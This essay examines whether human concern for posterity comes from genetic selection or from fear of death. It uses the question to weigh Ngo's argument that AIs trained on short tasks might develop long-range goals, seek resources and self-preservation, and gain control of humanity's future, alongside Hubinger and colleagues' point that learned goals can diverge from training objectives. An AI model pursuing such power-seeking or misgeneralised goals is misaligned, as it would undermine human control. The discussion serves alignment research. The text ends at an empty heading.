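# Why Humans Care About Posterity: Gene Propagation, Fear of Death, and What They Suggest About AI Goals

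## The question and why AI researchers ask it

Concern for posterity means caring about the people who will live after one's death, whether or not they are one's descendants. Grandparents show it when they set up trusts for children not yet born, novelists when they worry about how later readers will take their books, and engineers when they try to design nuclear waste stores that will stay shut for ten thousand years. Moral philosophers argue over how much the living owe to later generations, while biologists and psychologists have given conflicting answers to the question of why people care about those generations at all. That question also matters to AI safety researchers because humans are the one known case of a generally intelligent agent with goals that reach centuries ahead, and how humans acquired such goals may hint at what a machine could learn.

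In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) observed that some people hope to affect the whole world over centuries, millennia or longer. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.) Yet in his view "there was never significant evolutionary selection" for humans who cared about events several centuries away or on the other side of the earth. Human goals took shape in a fairly limited ancestral environment and then grew far beyond it. An AI that learns on small, short tasks might therefore also develop very large goals, even if nobody deliberately trained it to have them.

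The size of an AI's goals matters to Ngo because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help an agent towards almost any final goal. Ngo cautions that these aims are useful only to an agent whose final goals are large enough. An AI that only wants to finish this afternoon's task has little use for vast numbers of computers. Anyone who fears that AIs will seek power over humans therefore needs a reason to expect them to have large goals, and Ngo offers the human case as one such reason.

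Ngo did not think the argument was conclusive. The last part of *AGI safety from first principles* divides the case for concern into four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will pursue long-term and large-scale goals, that these goals will by default conflict with what humans want, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo was least confident in the claim about long-term goals. He also granted that his arguments about AI goals might rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he saw no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without some of it.

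### How a goal could grow

Ngo proposes that an agent frames its goals in the concepts it has, so when a concept expands to cover new cases, the goal expands too. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of readers' remarks on his draft with his replies, he gives the example of a person raised to want to be the most important member of the tribe, who then discovers that there are a million other tribes. The person might still want to be first in the home tribe, or might come to want to be the most important person anywhere. Ngo suggests that caring about "the future" could work the same way. Someone who learns that the future is far longer than they had supposed may come to care about all of it.

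Ben Garfinkel, one of the readers, did not find it natural to call this generalisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, described it without assuming that a goal expands. In his account, natural selection favoured ancestors who became important in their tribes. Seeking importance within the tribe and seeking it without limit would have served them equally well, so which disposition a modern person has is close to an accident, though the unlimited one is simpler and perhaps therefore more likely. On this description, the large goal was present from the start but did not show in ancestral conditions.

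Ngo calls it likely in the text that goals will generalise to larger scales, but in replies to comments he said he was quite uncertain whether that would happen by default. He thought a bounded goal was the more natural outcome for a task like managing one particular factory. He gave the example of a person who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but most people never consider it, even when money doesn't matter, because they just want to get a coffee in the normal way. Some people treat all their goals like this, and an AI could too. Concern for posterity can also be bounded, since many people who say they care about the future mean the next thirty years.

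AIs could also acquire long-range goals in a more ordinary way that does not depend on any of this. Ngo expects developers to aim for such goals deliberately, because an AI doing the work of a chief executive has to choose between actions based on their consequences years or decades later.

### Design objectives and learned goals

Ngo's argument depends on distinguishing the design objective, which is what a selection or training process rewards, from the learned goal, which is what the resulting agent pursues. An agent can serve a design objective without having a corresponding goal. Insects, for example, keep a complex colony running without understanding what it is for.

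Contraception is the standard human example. Natural selection favored reproduction, and one of the motives it left in people is a desire for sex. For most of human history, that desire led to children often enough that people did not need a separate wish to reproduce. Couples who use contraception satisfy the desire without reproducing, and they do not feel that anything has gone wrong. They know that the biological function of sex is reproduction, but this knowledge does not make reproduction their goal.

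Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw the same lesson from the decision not to have children, and add a toy case that shows how the gap could arise in a machine. A training process rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and in every training maze the door is red. An agent that has learned to reach doors and an agent that has learned to reach red things will earn identical scores. Their behavior will differ only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. Contraception is like the blue door because it separates what people pursue from the gene propagation that evolution selected for. Hubinger and colleagues caution that the comparison with evolution is an evocative analogy, which they don't expect to survive close scrutiny.

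Contraception and posterity are slightly different sorts of mismatch, though. With contraception, the learned goal differs from the design objective in content, because people want sex or closeness, while selection rewarded offspring. Ngo's claim about posterity is about how far into the future people's goals extend. People want things to go well in the year 2500, and he doubts that selection ever rewarded anyone for wanting that. Someone could accept the lesson of contraception and reject the claim about posterity, for instance by holding that selection rewards whatever benefits a lineage, however late the benefit comes.

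Long-range effects also don't prove long-range goals. Humans took over the planet across thousands of years, but as Ngo points out, no one had to plan on that timescale. Many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. The narrower behaviour that needs explaining is a person choosing one act over another because of what will happen after they are dead.

### What natural selection rewards

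"Reproduction" is a loose name for evolution's design objective. Biologists use the more exact term "inclusive fitness", which means an organism's genetic success through its own offspring and through its effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely related the relatives are. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964 and set the weight at one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling, one eighth for a cousin and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible. If a woman helps her sister raise two children who would otherwise not have lived, she adds as much to her inclusive fitness as she would by having one extra child of her own. The same help to a cousin adds a quarter as much. Hamilton's rule follows from this accounting and gives the conditions under which selection favours an act that helps a relative but reduces the actor's own reproduction.

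In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend inclusive fitness against biologists who want to replace it, and stress that each offspring must count only once. In some species, young adults put off breeding and help raise the offspring of others, then later receive the same kind of help themselves. Wild and West credit the offspring raised through this later help to the later helpers. Crediting them to the recipient as well would count them twice and make helping look more advantageous than it is.

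They also say that selection makes organisms appear *as if* they had been designed to maximise fitness, and that even this is an approximation. The claim describes how organisms look from outside and leaves open what, if anything, they are trying to do.

### The evolutionary reason and the felt motive

Biologists have an established way to describe this difference. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces it to Ernst Mayr and Niko Tinbergen. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a trait and how that mechanism develops in the individual. An evolutionary explanation describes the trait's history and the advantage it gave. In Nesse's example, fever, a full account of how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature doesn't explain why bodies that do this fared better than those that didn't.

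The same distinction applies to behaviour. Mayr's example, which *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* recounts, was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south one night in late August. The bird migrated because ancestors with the same inherited habit had reproduced successfully, but it need not have had reproduction, or anything else, as its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains human curiosity in a similar way. Ancestors who made certain kinds of inquiry left more descendants, and those descendants inherited an interest in finding things out. Yudkowsky thinks a creature could in principle reason from the single explicit aim of reproducing, but evolution did not make humans that way.

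The distinction rules out two bad arguments about why people care about posterity. A man who wants his grandchildren to inherit a decent world is not secretly trying to spread his genes, even if such wants exist because they spread genes. His sincerity is also no evidence against a genetic explanation, because that explanation doesn't require him to think about genes, and so he can't confirm or refute it by introspection.

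### Descendants, works and strangers

People who care about posterity may care about their own descendants, about leaving a lasting reputation, book, firm or institution, or about future people in general, most of whom will be unrelated to them and will never have heard of them. A single act can serve all three concerns, as when someone endows a university that bears the family name and admits the founder's great-grandchildren along with everyone else. But people can also act on one of these concerns without another. A childless poet who revises old verses for a posthumous edition has no descendants to provide for, and someone who pays for asteroid detection anonymously helps future people without building a reputation.

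An account may explain one of these and fail on another. Hamilton's weights readily explain concern for grandchildren but don't directly explain concern for strangers, whose weight is close to zero. A fear of being forgotten might explain the poet, but it less obviously explains the anonymous donor. Evidence that people favour their kin in their wills would do little to explain why anyone cares about the climate in 2500. Ngo's examples, people who want to change the world over millennia, concern works and strangers far more than heirs, so an account that explains only concern for descendants would not affect his argument.

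### The accounts in outline

According to the gene-propagation account, people care about posterity because this concern, or the motives behind it, helped their ancestors pass on their genes. Ancestors who cared about what would happen after they died left more surviving kin, and their descendants inherited the tendency.

According to the mortality-avoidance account, humans care about posterity because they have a drive not to die. Since they know that death is certain, they seek substitutes for survival, above all symbolic immortality, the sense that something of oneself continues through children, works, reputation or a group. The best-known version of this account is terror management theory, a research programme in social psychology.

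On the third view, neither is needed, because ordinary motives such as affection for other people would be enough to produce the concern in people who can think about distant times and whose culture teaches them to do so.

The gene-propagation and fear-of-death accounts overlap. A drive to avoid death presumably evolved because it kept ancestors alive long enough to breed, so a gene-propagation account that counted every motive with a genetic benefit would include the fear-of-death account. In Nesse's terms, the first gives an evolutionary reason and the second a proximate mechanism, and a person could consistently believe both.

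The accounts do conflict over how the concern came to extend so far into the future. On the stronger form of the gene-propagation account, selection favoured a goal that already extended past the individual's death. On the mortality-avoidance account, and on most versions of the third view, selection favoured a short-range goal, such as escaping immediate danger or looking after people nearby, and the long-range goal grew out of it once humans could think far enough ahead. The difference matters in practice for anyone who trains an AI. If selection rewarded the long-range goal itself, human concern for posterity is a case of an agent learning roughly what its design objective favoured, and gives little reason to expect long-range goals from training that rewards only short-range results. If the long-range goal grew out of a short-range one, Ngo's precedent holds, and an AI might likewise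 come to care about outcomes later than any its training scored.

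## Concern for posterity as a product of genetic selection

The gene-propagation account has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, people aim to propagate their genes, perhaps without knowing it, and they care about posterity because it will carry copies of those genes. In the weak form, people have other motives, such as love of their children, which spread because ancestors who had them passed on more of their genes.

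In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky defends the weak form. He points out that nobody had a concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. That alone doesn't refute the strong form, since a thirsty animal can seek water without a concept of hydrogen. But he also describes how people would behave if they cared only about inclusive fitness. They would give up sweets as soon as sweets began to harm their chances of reproducing. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were so ill that they used more resources than they contributed. Real grandmothers don't behave this way. Wills, birth rates and thought experiments about replacing a child's DNA offer further tests of the strong form.

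Yudkowsky explains the mixture of human motives by the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences. Genes could build a brain that found fat rewarding, even though the animal could not work out that a youngster who eats fat in autumn is more likely to live through the winter. Such a reward worked if it came soon after the behaviour and was reliably associated with later reproduction. Animals evolved rewards for eating, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors began to reason about consequences, they used the new ability to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing all these rewards with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain all at once, and evolution can only make small changes to what is already there.

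This argument rests on how evolution works, not on experimental evidence, and it leaves open how far into the future the evolved motives extend. Parental love already extends past the parent's death in one sense, because loving parents want their children to do well for their whole lives. Arithmetic can partly answer how much further selection could have extended this concern.

### Hamilton's rule and grandmothers

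According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them, which for a grandchild is one quarter. Suppose a woman has enough food to raise one more child of her own, or can give the food to her grandchildren. If the gift would let the grandchildren raise five more children between them, rb is 5/4, which is greater than c = 1, so selection favours giving. If it would let them raise only three more, rb is 3/4 and selection favours keeping the food.

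The rule applies even if the helper dies before the benefit arrives. The grandchildren in the example may have their extra children after the woman has died, and in a population of constant size those children count just the same. So selection can favor an act because of its effects after the actor's death.

The grandmother hypothesis applies this reasoning to menopause. Women often live for decades after their last birth, which is puzzling if selection favours only traits that increase an individual's own number of offspring. The hypothesis is that older women who helped their daughters feed and raise children left more descendants than women who didn't, so selection favoured both a long life after childbearing and an attachment to grandchildren. A woman who can have no more children gives up almost no offspring of her own by helping a daughter, so even modest help can satisfy the rule.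 She still gives up something, because time spent on one daughter's children can't be spent on another's.

Biologists disagree over whether grandmothers' help was valuable enough to explain why menopause evolved. It is more plausible that selection favoured care for grandchildren once women lived past menopause, which would mean that selection produced concern extending two generations. But a grandmother usually knows her grandchildren and can see when they are hungry, and nobody has that kind of contact with the people of the twenty-fifth century.

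### The stake in distant descendants

Suppose every person has two surviving children. Each person then has four grandchildren and, more generally, 2ⁿ descendants in generation n. Each child receives half of a parent's genes, so a descendant in generation n carries on average (1/2)ⁿ of the ancestor's genes. The expected total across all descendants in any generation is therefore 2ⁿ × (1/2)ⁿ = 1, equivalent to one copy of the ancestor's genome.

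| Generation | Years ahead (at 29 per generation) | Descendants | Expected share in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 58 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 145 | 32 | 1/32 | 1 |
| 10 | 290 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| 20 | 580 | 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 |

"Genes" here means the variants in which people differ. Yudkowsky notes that humans share about 95 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees, so the number of shared genes can't be what matters. The shares are averages, because chance decides which half of a parent's genes a child receives. After ten generations, many descendants will carry none of an ancestor's distinctive variants.

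The calculation assumes that relatives do not intermarry. Thirty generations would then give more than a billion descendants, but real family lines merge long before that. Merging leaves fewer distinct descendants, some with a larger expected share, but the expected total stays at 1 as long as people average two surviving children.

The genetic value of helping distant descendants depends on the kind of help. Improving the prospects of every descendant in the tenth generation by one per cent would be worth as much, genetically, as doing the same for both children. Someone whose goal was gene propagation would therefore have no reason to care less about the tenth generation as a whole than about the children. But help that reaches only one person at a time, such as a meal or a blanket, loses half its genetic value with each generation.

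### Rogers on time preference

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers used this halving to work out how impatient selection should have made people. Time preference is the degree to which someone prefers a benefit now to the same benefit later, which economists express as an annual rate. Rogers assumed that human time preferences were in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation that changed them could spread. He reasoned that people should then be indifferent between two options that have the same effect on their fitness.

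He then considered a mother who can either use a resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the return one generation later, at the age her mother is today. Since the two women benefit at the same age, they have the same expected number of births ahead of them, and that factor cancels. If the population is constant, the only remaining difference is relatedness. A rare gene in the mother has one chance in two of being in the daughter, so the mother should invest only if the return is at least double. If i is the annual rate, T the length of a generation and ρ the rate of population growth, then

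e^(iT) = 2e^(ρT), and so i = (ln 2)/T + ρ.

Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from the population of Taiwan in 1906, and he set ρ close to zero because human numbers grew very slowly until the last few centuries. This gives 0.693/28.9 = 0.024, or about 2 per cent a year, which he thought agreed reasonably well with real long-term interest rates. The 2 in the formula comes from sexual reproduction. If children were genetic copies of a single parent, relatedness would be 1 and the ln 2 term would vanish, leaving only population growth.

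For this result, Rogers also assumed that each benefit goes to a single recipient, affects survival but not fertility, and has small effects. He also ignored culture. He conceded that a model of selection predicts less well where people learn their preferences from others, but thought the loss of accuracy might be minor.

In a fuller version, Rogers made the recipient uncertain. The benefit goes to whichever person, the investor or a descendant, can gain the most genetically from it when it arrives. Using birth data from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard table of death rates, he calculated that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit due at age 40 at about 53 per cent of its face value, an average discount of 3.2 per cent a year. For delays of more than fifty years, people of all ages should discount at about 2 per cent a year. Older parents can be an exception to the general preference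 for early benefits, because a parent who will have few more children may gain more genetically from a later benefit to a fertile child than from an equal benefit to herself now. The grandmother hypothesis rests on the same idea.

Under Rogers's rule, a benefit to a child has half the weight of a benefit to oneself, a benefit to a grandchild has a quarter, and a benefit to a descendant ten generations away has 1/1,024. After 500 years the weight would be about 1/160,000, and people with these preferences would hardly care what happened then. But Rogers followed descendants through only five generations, up to about a century after the ancestor's birth, so weights for longer spans are extrapolations. The discount also assumes that only one descendant benefits. If a benefit could reach every descendant in a generation, the doubling of their number each generation would offset the halving of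 their relatedness to the ancestor, and relatedness would give no reason to discount.

### Corrections to Rogers

Robson and Szentes's (2008) comment on Rogers, also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, supported his general approach but rejected his figure of 2 per cent. A mother of 20 might save for her newborn daughter to use at 20, and a mother of 30 might save for hers to use at 30. Each would be indifferent to saving if the money doubled by then, which takes about 3.5 per cent a year over twenty years but only 2.3 per cent over thirty. No single interest rate can leave both mothers indifferent, so at any rate most transfers of this kind will either not happen or be as large as possible, and Rogers's formula won't hold for them.

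Robson and Szentes built an example in which people live for at most three periods. Parents provide for their newborns but make no transfer of the sort Rogers considered. The parents' trade-off depends on how resources affect survival at different ages as well as on relatedness. Robson and Szentes also objected that Rogers treated all offspring as equally valuable, although a child who inherits more is more likely to survive and reproduce. In their example, this mistake makes predicted saving too low. Rogers also did not allow for the chance that the daughter dies before the return arrives.

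Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, questioned whether sexual reproduction makes people impatient. In their model, each parent divides resources between staying alive and keeping newborns alive. Because a newborn has only a 50% chance of carrying a parent's rare gene, parents keep more for themselves than they would if children were copies of them. But this chance is the same for this year's newborns and next year's, so it cancels out when a parent compares the two years. Adults who keep more for themselves are also more likely to be alive next year, which is a reason to be more patient.

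In this model, patient parents give less to their children, so greater patience isn't the same as greater concern for posterity. Rogers's single rate combined people's willingness to wait with the weight they give to descendants, but the two can move in opposite directions.

The simplest biological models have people discount the future at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that selection favours higher rates when risks to survival affect a whole population at once. Robson and colleagues cite hunter-gatherer death rates of about 1 per cent a year at age 10 and 4 per cent at 60, so with no population growth the simplest models predict fairly patient people. Collins, in a blog post on the dispute, *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, reports that measured discount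 rates are typically above 10 per cent a year, far higher than Rogers or the simplest models would predict. Rogers also expected discounting to peak in young adulthood, whereas *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that it is probably U-shaped over a lifetime.

Neither Rogers nor his critics derived a concern for people who live centuries later. They studied help within families, mostly from parents to children, and kinship explains little about concern for strangers. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses whether partiality towards family could justify giving less weight to later generations. He points out that such partiality gives no reason to care less about unrelated people because they live later. He also argues that partiality adds to the concern owed to everyone, so a remote descendant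 should never count for less than a stranger alive today. With a constant discount of 1.5 per cent a year, a descendant living 500 years from now would count for less than that stranger unless one relative alive today counted for more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive "clan loyalty".

Mogensen's argument is about ethics, but it points to a gap in the genetic account. If people have some basic concern for everyone, present or future, relatedness can explain only the additional concern they feel for their own families.

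### Distant effects were hard to predict

Selection can favour foresight only if acting on it reliably helps. Robson and Szentes mention that adults in foraging societies give children a great deal of food, which supports them while they learn to hunt. The benefit takes years to appear, but it recurs in every generation, so selection can favour generous parents even if none of them predicts anything. A forager's actions had no such regular effect on descendants three hundred years later. Suppose a family builds a fish trap that has an 80 per cent chance, in each generation, of surviving and staying in the family. The chance that it lasts ten generations is about 11 per cent, and the builders must do all the work at the start.

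*Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* (Villmoare, Klein and colleagues, 2024) models how time and uncertainty limit the decision strategies that evolution can favour in different species. It contrasts the preference of humans and other animals for quick rewards with the complicated development that organisms complete over months or years. One plausible reason is that development follows much the same steps each time, so genes can encode it, while the distant results of a choice depend on changing circumstances.

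A defender of the genetic account can reply that ancestors didn't need to predict the distant effects of their motives if those motives also brought benefits sooner. Someone who wanted the clan's hunting grounds to stay rich for ever would have looked after them this year, and the clan's children would have eaten better within a decade. Selection could have favoured the open-ended wish because of these early results. But it would have favoured a wish for the grounds to stay rich for fifty years just as strongly. Selection would then explain why people care for the land, but not why their concern has no time limit. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that unlimited ambition is close to an accident.

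### Benefits that everyone shares

A gene spreads when its carriers leave more offspring than other people do, so an act that helps everybody equally does nothing to spread it. For example, a population of 1,000 might include 100 people with a gene that disposes them to protect the future of the whole population. Suppose their efforts raise the next generation from 1,000 people to 1,100. If everyone shares equally in the gain, there are now 110 carriers, still 10 per cent. If the effort also leaves the carriers with 2 per cent fewer offspring, they number about 108 out of 1,098, or 9.8 per cent. Over many generations the gene becomes rarer, even though its carriers' efforts benefit everyone.

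Rogers's formula includes population growth for the same reason. He weighted each birth by the fraction of the population it made up, so one birth counts for less when there are more people. The argument holds even for preventing extinction. If carriers of a gene avert a disaster that would have killed everyone, the non-carriers survive too, and the gene is no more common than before.

This also weakens the case for long-range concern that the descendant calculation seemed to support. A person's expected stake in the population a thousand years ahead is still 1, but by then their descendants are so numerous and so mixed with everyone else's that nobody could help them without helping the rest of the population about as much. The constant stake would matter to selection only if an ancestor could direct help to those descendants in particular. A family can do this for a few generations by keeping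 a herd or a piece of land, but it is very unlikely to manage it for thirty.

The argument assumes that people who help later generations gain no advantage over those who don't. But people who visibly work for the common future may win allies or mates because their neighbours admire them. Selection could favour public spirit in this way, but the reward would come from living people and would be just as large if the work had no effect on later generations.

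### Selection between groups

Selection may also act between groups. In a hypothetical case, one group of 100 people has 80 helpers and another has 20. Helpers leave fewer offspring than their neighbours in both groups, so their share falls from 80 to 75 per cent in the first and from 20 to 15 per cent in the second. But the first group doubles to 200 because it has more helpers, while the second stays at 100. The two groups together now have 165 helpers among 300 people, so the helpers' overall share has risen from 50 to 55 per cent even though it fell in each group.

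For this to continue, the groups have to stay different. Migration makes them more alike, and non-helpers gain ground within every group before the benefit arrives, especially if the delay is long. If helpers leave a fifth fewer offspring than non-helpers in each generation, a group that starts with 80 per cent helpers has about 30 per cent after ten generations, roughly when a benefit planned for three centuries ahead would begin to arrive. If they leave only 2 per cent fewer, it still has about 77 per cent. Selection between groups could therefore sustain a mild concern for the distant future much more easily than one that greatly reduces how many offspring helpers leave.

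Biologists have argued since the 1960s about how often real populations meet these conditions. Even where human groups met them, selection would favor loyalty to the future of one's own group, possibly at the expense of its rivals. That would explain why some people want their nation or religion to last forever better than it would explain why others want to protect humanity as a whole.

### Kindness that spills over to strangers

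Another reply is that concern for distant strangers is a by-product of selection for kindness towards relatives. People can't perceive relatedness directly, so they respond to signs of it, such as having grown up together or living close by. If most of the children in an ancestral camp were relatives, a general kindness towards nearby children would have satisfied Hamilton's rule often enough to spread. City dwellers still have this disposition, although most of the children around them are unrelated to them. *Thou Art Godshatter* treats the enjoyment of chocolate and recorded music similarly, as something people pursue whether or not it still helps them reproduce. Someone who pictures a child in the year 2500 may therefore feel some of the kindness that ancestors felt towards the children in their camp.

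This is probably the best version of the weak form, because it covers unrelated people and doesn't require ancestors to have foreseen anything. But almost any kindness could count as spillover from kindness to kin, so to be testable it would have to predict where the spillover stops, for instance that people care more about a future child they can picture than about a population figure. Accepting it also means accepting most of what Ngo claimed about selection, since something else must still explain why that kindness extends over centuries.

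## Concern for posterity as a response to death

Kindness that extends from kin to strangers could explain why people care about others, but not why they care about people who will live centuries from now. The wish not to die might explain this, because it has no time limit. Someone who doesn't want to die today usually doesn't want to die tomorrow or next year either. If concern for posterity grew out of this wish, it would also have no time limit, and it could have arisen without selection for thinking about the twenty-fifth century.

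The mortality-avoidance account begins with animals inheriting ways of avoiding danger. Once a species can think far enough ahead, its members can picture their own deaths even when nothing threatens them. They then learn from watching others die that no precaution works forever. Because they want to go on living but can't, they turn to things that will outlast their bodies, such as children, books or a nation.

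*An Appreciative View of the Brighter Side of Terror Management Processes* (Vail and Juhl, 2015) illustrates the earlier steps with a gazelle and an office worker. Both would feel anxious and try to escape if they faced a hungry cheetah. But only the office worker can sit safely at her desk and reflect that she will die one day. She can't physically escape that death, so she has to look for some other remedy.

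### Diotima, Becker and Lifton

A version of this idea appears in Plato's *Symposium*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates reports a conversation with Diotima, a wise woman from Mantinea who may not have existed. She gets him to agree that people love what is good and want to possess it for ever. Nobody can do that without living for ever, so she concludes that everyone who loves the good must also desire immortality. She says mortal creatures can only approximate immortality, by leaving something new behind in place of the old.

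Diotima says that some people seek immortality by having children, who they hope will preserve their memory. Others pursue fame, and she thinks they will run greater risks for it than for their children. Others produce poems, laws or wisdom. She suggests that anyone who thinks of Homer would rather have offspring like his than human children, and that cities have built temples to honour people for their works but never for their children. Her argument starts from love rather than fear of death. The people she describes want good things to be theirs always, and death matters because it would prevent this.

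In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that humans can't bear knowing they will die and build their cultures largely to deny it. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, his central claim was that fear of death is "the mainspring of human activity". Becker thought every culture offers its members a way to be heroes by telling them what makes a life count, and that people who meet these standards can feel they are more than animals that will rot.

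Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bombing, was more sympathetic to the wish to continue. He thought people could have a sense of symbolic immortality while fully accepting that they would die, and he didn't regard that sense as mere denial. Lifton distinguished five modes of symbolic immortality. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* begins its list with the biological mode, in which people feel connected to the past through their parents and to the future through their children. Lifton extended this mode to the tribe, the nation and even the species. In the other four modes, people feel that they continue through their works and influence on others, a spiritual life beyond death, the natural world that will remain after they die, or moments of rapture in which time seems to stop.

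Not all of these modes of symbolic immortality give people a reason to care about posterity. A believer who expects to go to heaven doesn't need later generations to continue, and neither does a mystic in a moment of rapture. Someone who finds continuity in nature needs nature to survive, but might prefer it without people. Only the biological and creative modes depend on future people, the first on descendants and the second on readers and pupils. Fear of death could therefore produce a strong desire for symbolic immortality but no concern for posterity, depending on which mode a person's upbringing made available.

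### Terror management theory

In 1986, the social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into a testable theory. According to *What's Death Got to Do With It?* (Hart, 2019), they wanted to explain why people need self-esteem and why they find it hard to get along with those who are different from themselves.

Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007) describe the theory as follows in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*. Humans, like other animals, inherit many dispositions that keep them alive, but unlike other animals, they know that they will die and that death could come at any time. The conflict between this knowledge and the desire to live creates a potential for terror, which people control through a cultural worldview and self-esteem. A worldview is a set of shared beliefs that makes life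 seem orderly and meaningful and promises people who meet its standards some way of outlasting death. This may be literal, such as heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, such as a lasting achievement or membership of a group that will go on. Self-esteem is the sense of meeting those standards.

Nobody can check directly that a worldview is true or that their own life is significant, so people depend on others' agreement to strengthen these beliefs. People who reject a worldview weaken the protection it gives, which is how the theory explains hostility to outsiders. The theory describes terror as a "potential", and most people are not terrified most of the time. Terror management theorists take this as a sign that the defences are working. Calmness is therefore not evidence against the theory, which is one reason theorists rely on experiments that remind people of death and observe what changes.

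The theory doesn't assume that people care about posterity. It predicts that they will try to live up to whatever their culture values, which need not include the welfare of later generations. People may manage their terror of death by planting oaks for their grandchildren in one society and by buying an expensive car in another. Landau and colleagues list the desires for children and for luxury goods among the things that reminders of death increase. Hart observes that almost everything people strive for either supports continued life or could support symbolic immortality, and counts this breadth in the theory's favour. But the theory accounts for buying luxury cars as easily as for building nuclear waste stores. It therefore can't by itself explain why some people care about posterity and others don't, and most of that explanation would have to come from their culture.

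### The substitution problem

David Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, begins his critique of terror management theory with a joke by Woody Allen, who wanted to achieve "immortality through not dying" and not through his work. The joke illustrates the weakest step in the mortality-avoidance account. Children and books don't keep anyone alive, so it is unclear why an agent that wants not to die would accept them instead.

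Diotima's answer depends on a wide notion of the self. She points out that a person's hair, flesh, bones and blood change throughout life, as do their opinions, desires and fears. Even knowledge fades, and people keep it only by recalling it, which replaces the lost memory with a fresh one. What we call the survival of one person is already a series of replacements, each similar to the last, and a child or a body of work continues the series. Modern psychologists have similar ideas. Vail and Juhl suggest that people may want children so that aspects of themselves will "live on", and Hart describes a proposal that close relationships protect against fear of death partly because people come to include their partners in their sense of self.

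The two kinds of replacement clearly differ, since a woman expects to feel her own toothache next week but not her daughter's, and having a daughter doesn't usually make her content to die. The wide notion of self may also explain nothing. If we say that she cares about her daughter because her daughter is part of her extended self, but our only evidence for this extension is that she cares, we have only restated her concern. The idea would explain more if people first identified with some future person, perhaps because of a family resemblance, and began to care about that person's welfare as a result. Even then, it would explain concern for descendants and pupils better than concern for strangers in the year 2500.

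Terror management theorists answer differently. In their view, a substitute for survival only has to prevent anxiety, much as a dummy calms a baby without providing milk and contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without conceiving. If people act to keep anxiety away, writing a book can serve that purpose by making the author feel permanent, even though the author will still die.

Some experiments support this. Landau and colleagues describe one in which participants took a placebo. Some had heard that it would block anxiety, others that it would improve memory. Thinking about death made those who expected better memory favour a pro-American essay over an anti-American one more strongly, but it did not have this effect on those who expected protection from anxiety. In two further studies, participants read an article that presented near-death experiences either as evidence of an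 afterlife or as products of a failing brain. Thinking about death then made people trust flattering feedback about their personalities more, but only if they had read the sceptical article. This suggests that a promise of literal survival reduces the need for symbolic survival, as we would expect if both relieve the same worry. However, neither result concerns posterity directly, because participants were rating essays and feedback about themselves.

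These experiments also don't address the objection that people who act only to relieve anxiety should be satisfied with a comforting belief, even a false one. Suppose a novelist can choose between two futures. In one, her books survive for centuries but she dies believing that everyone will forget them. In the other, the books vanish within a year but she dies certain that they will last. If she wanted only relief, she would choose the second. Many authors would surely choose the first, and a father would more obviously prefer his children's actual safety to his own peace of mind. Relief may still have helped to create these goals. A person who repeatedly feels calmer after working on something lasting could come to value the work for itself, and would then want it to last even if that meant dying anxious.

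A third possibility is that planning for the time after death is a learned habit. People spend their lives making plans that take months or years, and staying alive is useful for nearly all of these plans. When death threatens a plan, a good planner looks for other means, such as making a will, training a successor or leaving instructions. On this view, children and works are among the things people wanted to stay alive for, rather than substitutes for survival, and people go on protecting them when they can no longer survive. Diotima's argument is closer to this view than to Becker's, since the people she describes want to live for ever to keep the good things they love.

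The habit of planning can't explain everything, though. A man who learns that he will die next month cancels his summer holiday but still pays his daughter's school fees. He is equally practised at both kinds of planning, but he wanted to enjoy the holiday himself, whereas he wanted his daughter to have an education whether or not he was there. So the habit leads people to plan beyond their own deaths only if they already have goals that don't require their presence. This solves the substitution problem, but it leaves the fear of death with only a small part in the explanation. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's thought experiments about humanity ending soon after one's own death raise the related possibility that people's present projects depend on there being a posterity at all.

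Relief from anxiety fits the mortality-avoidance account best of the three, because it keeps the fear of death as the cause and explains why an imperfect substitute might satisfy people. But it treats concern for posterity as a kind of consolation, and the concern doesn't look like that in people who make real sacrifices for an outcome they will never learn about.

### Where the fear of death comes from

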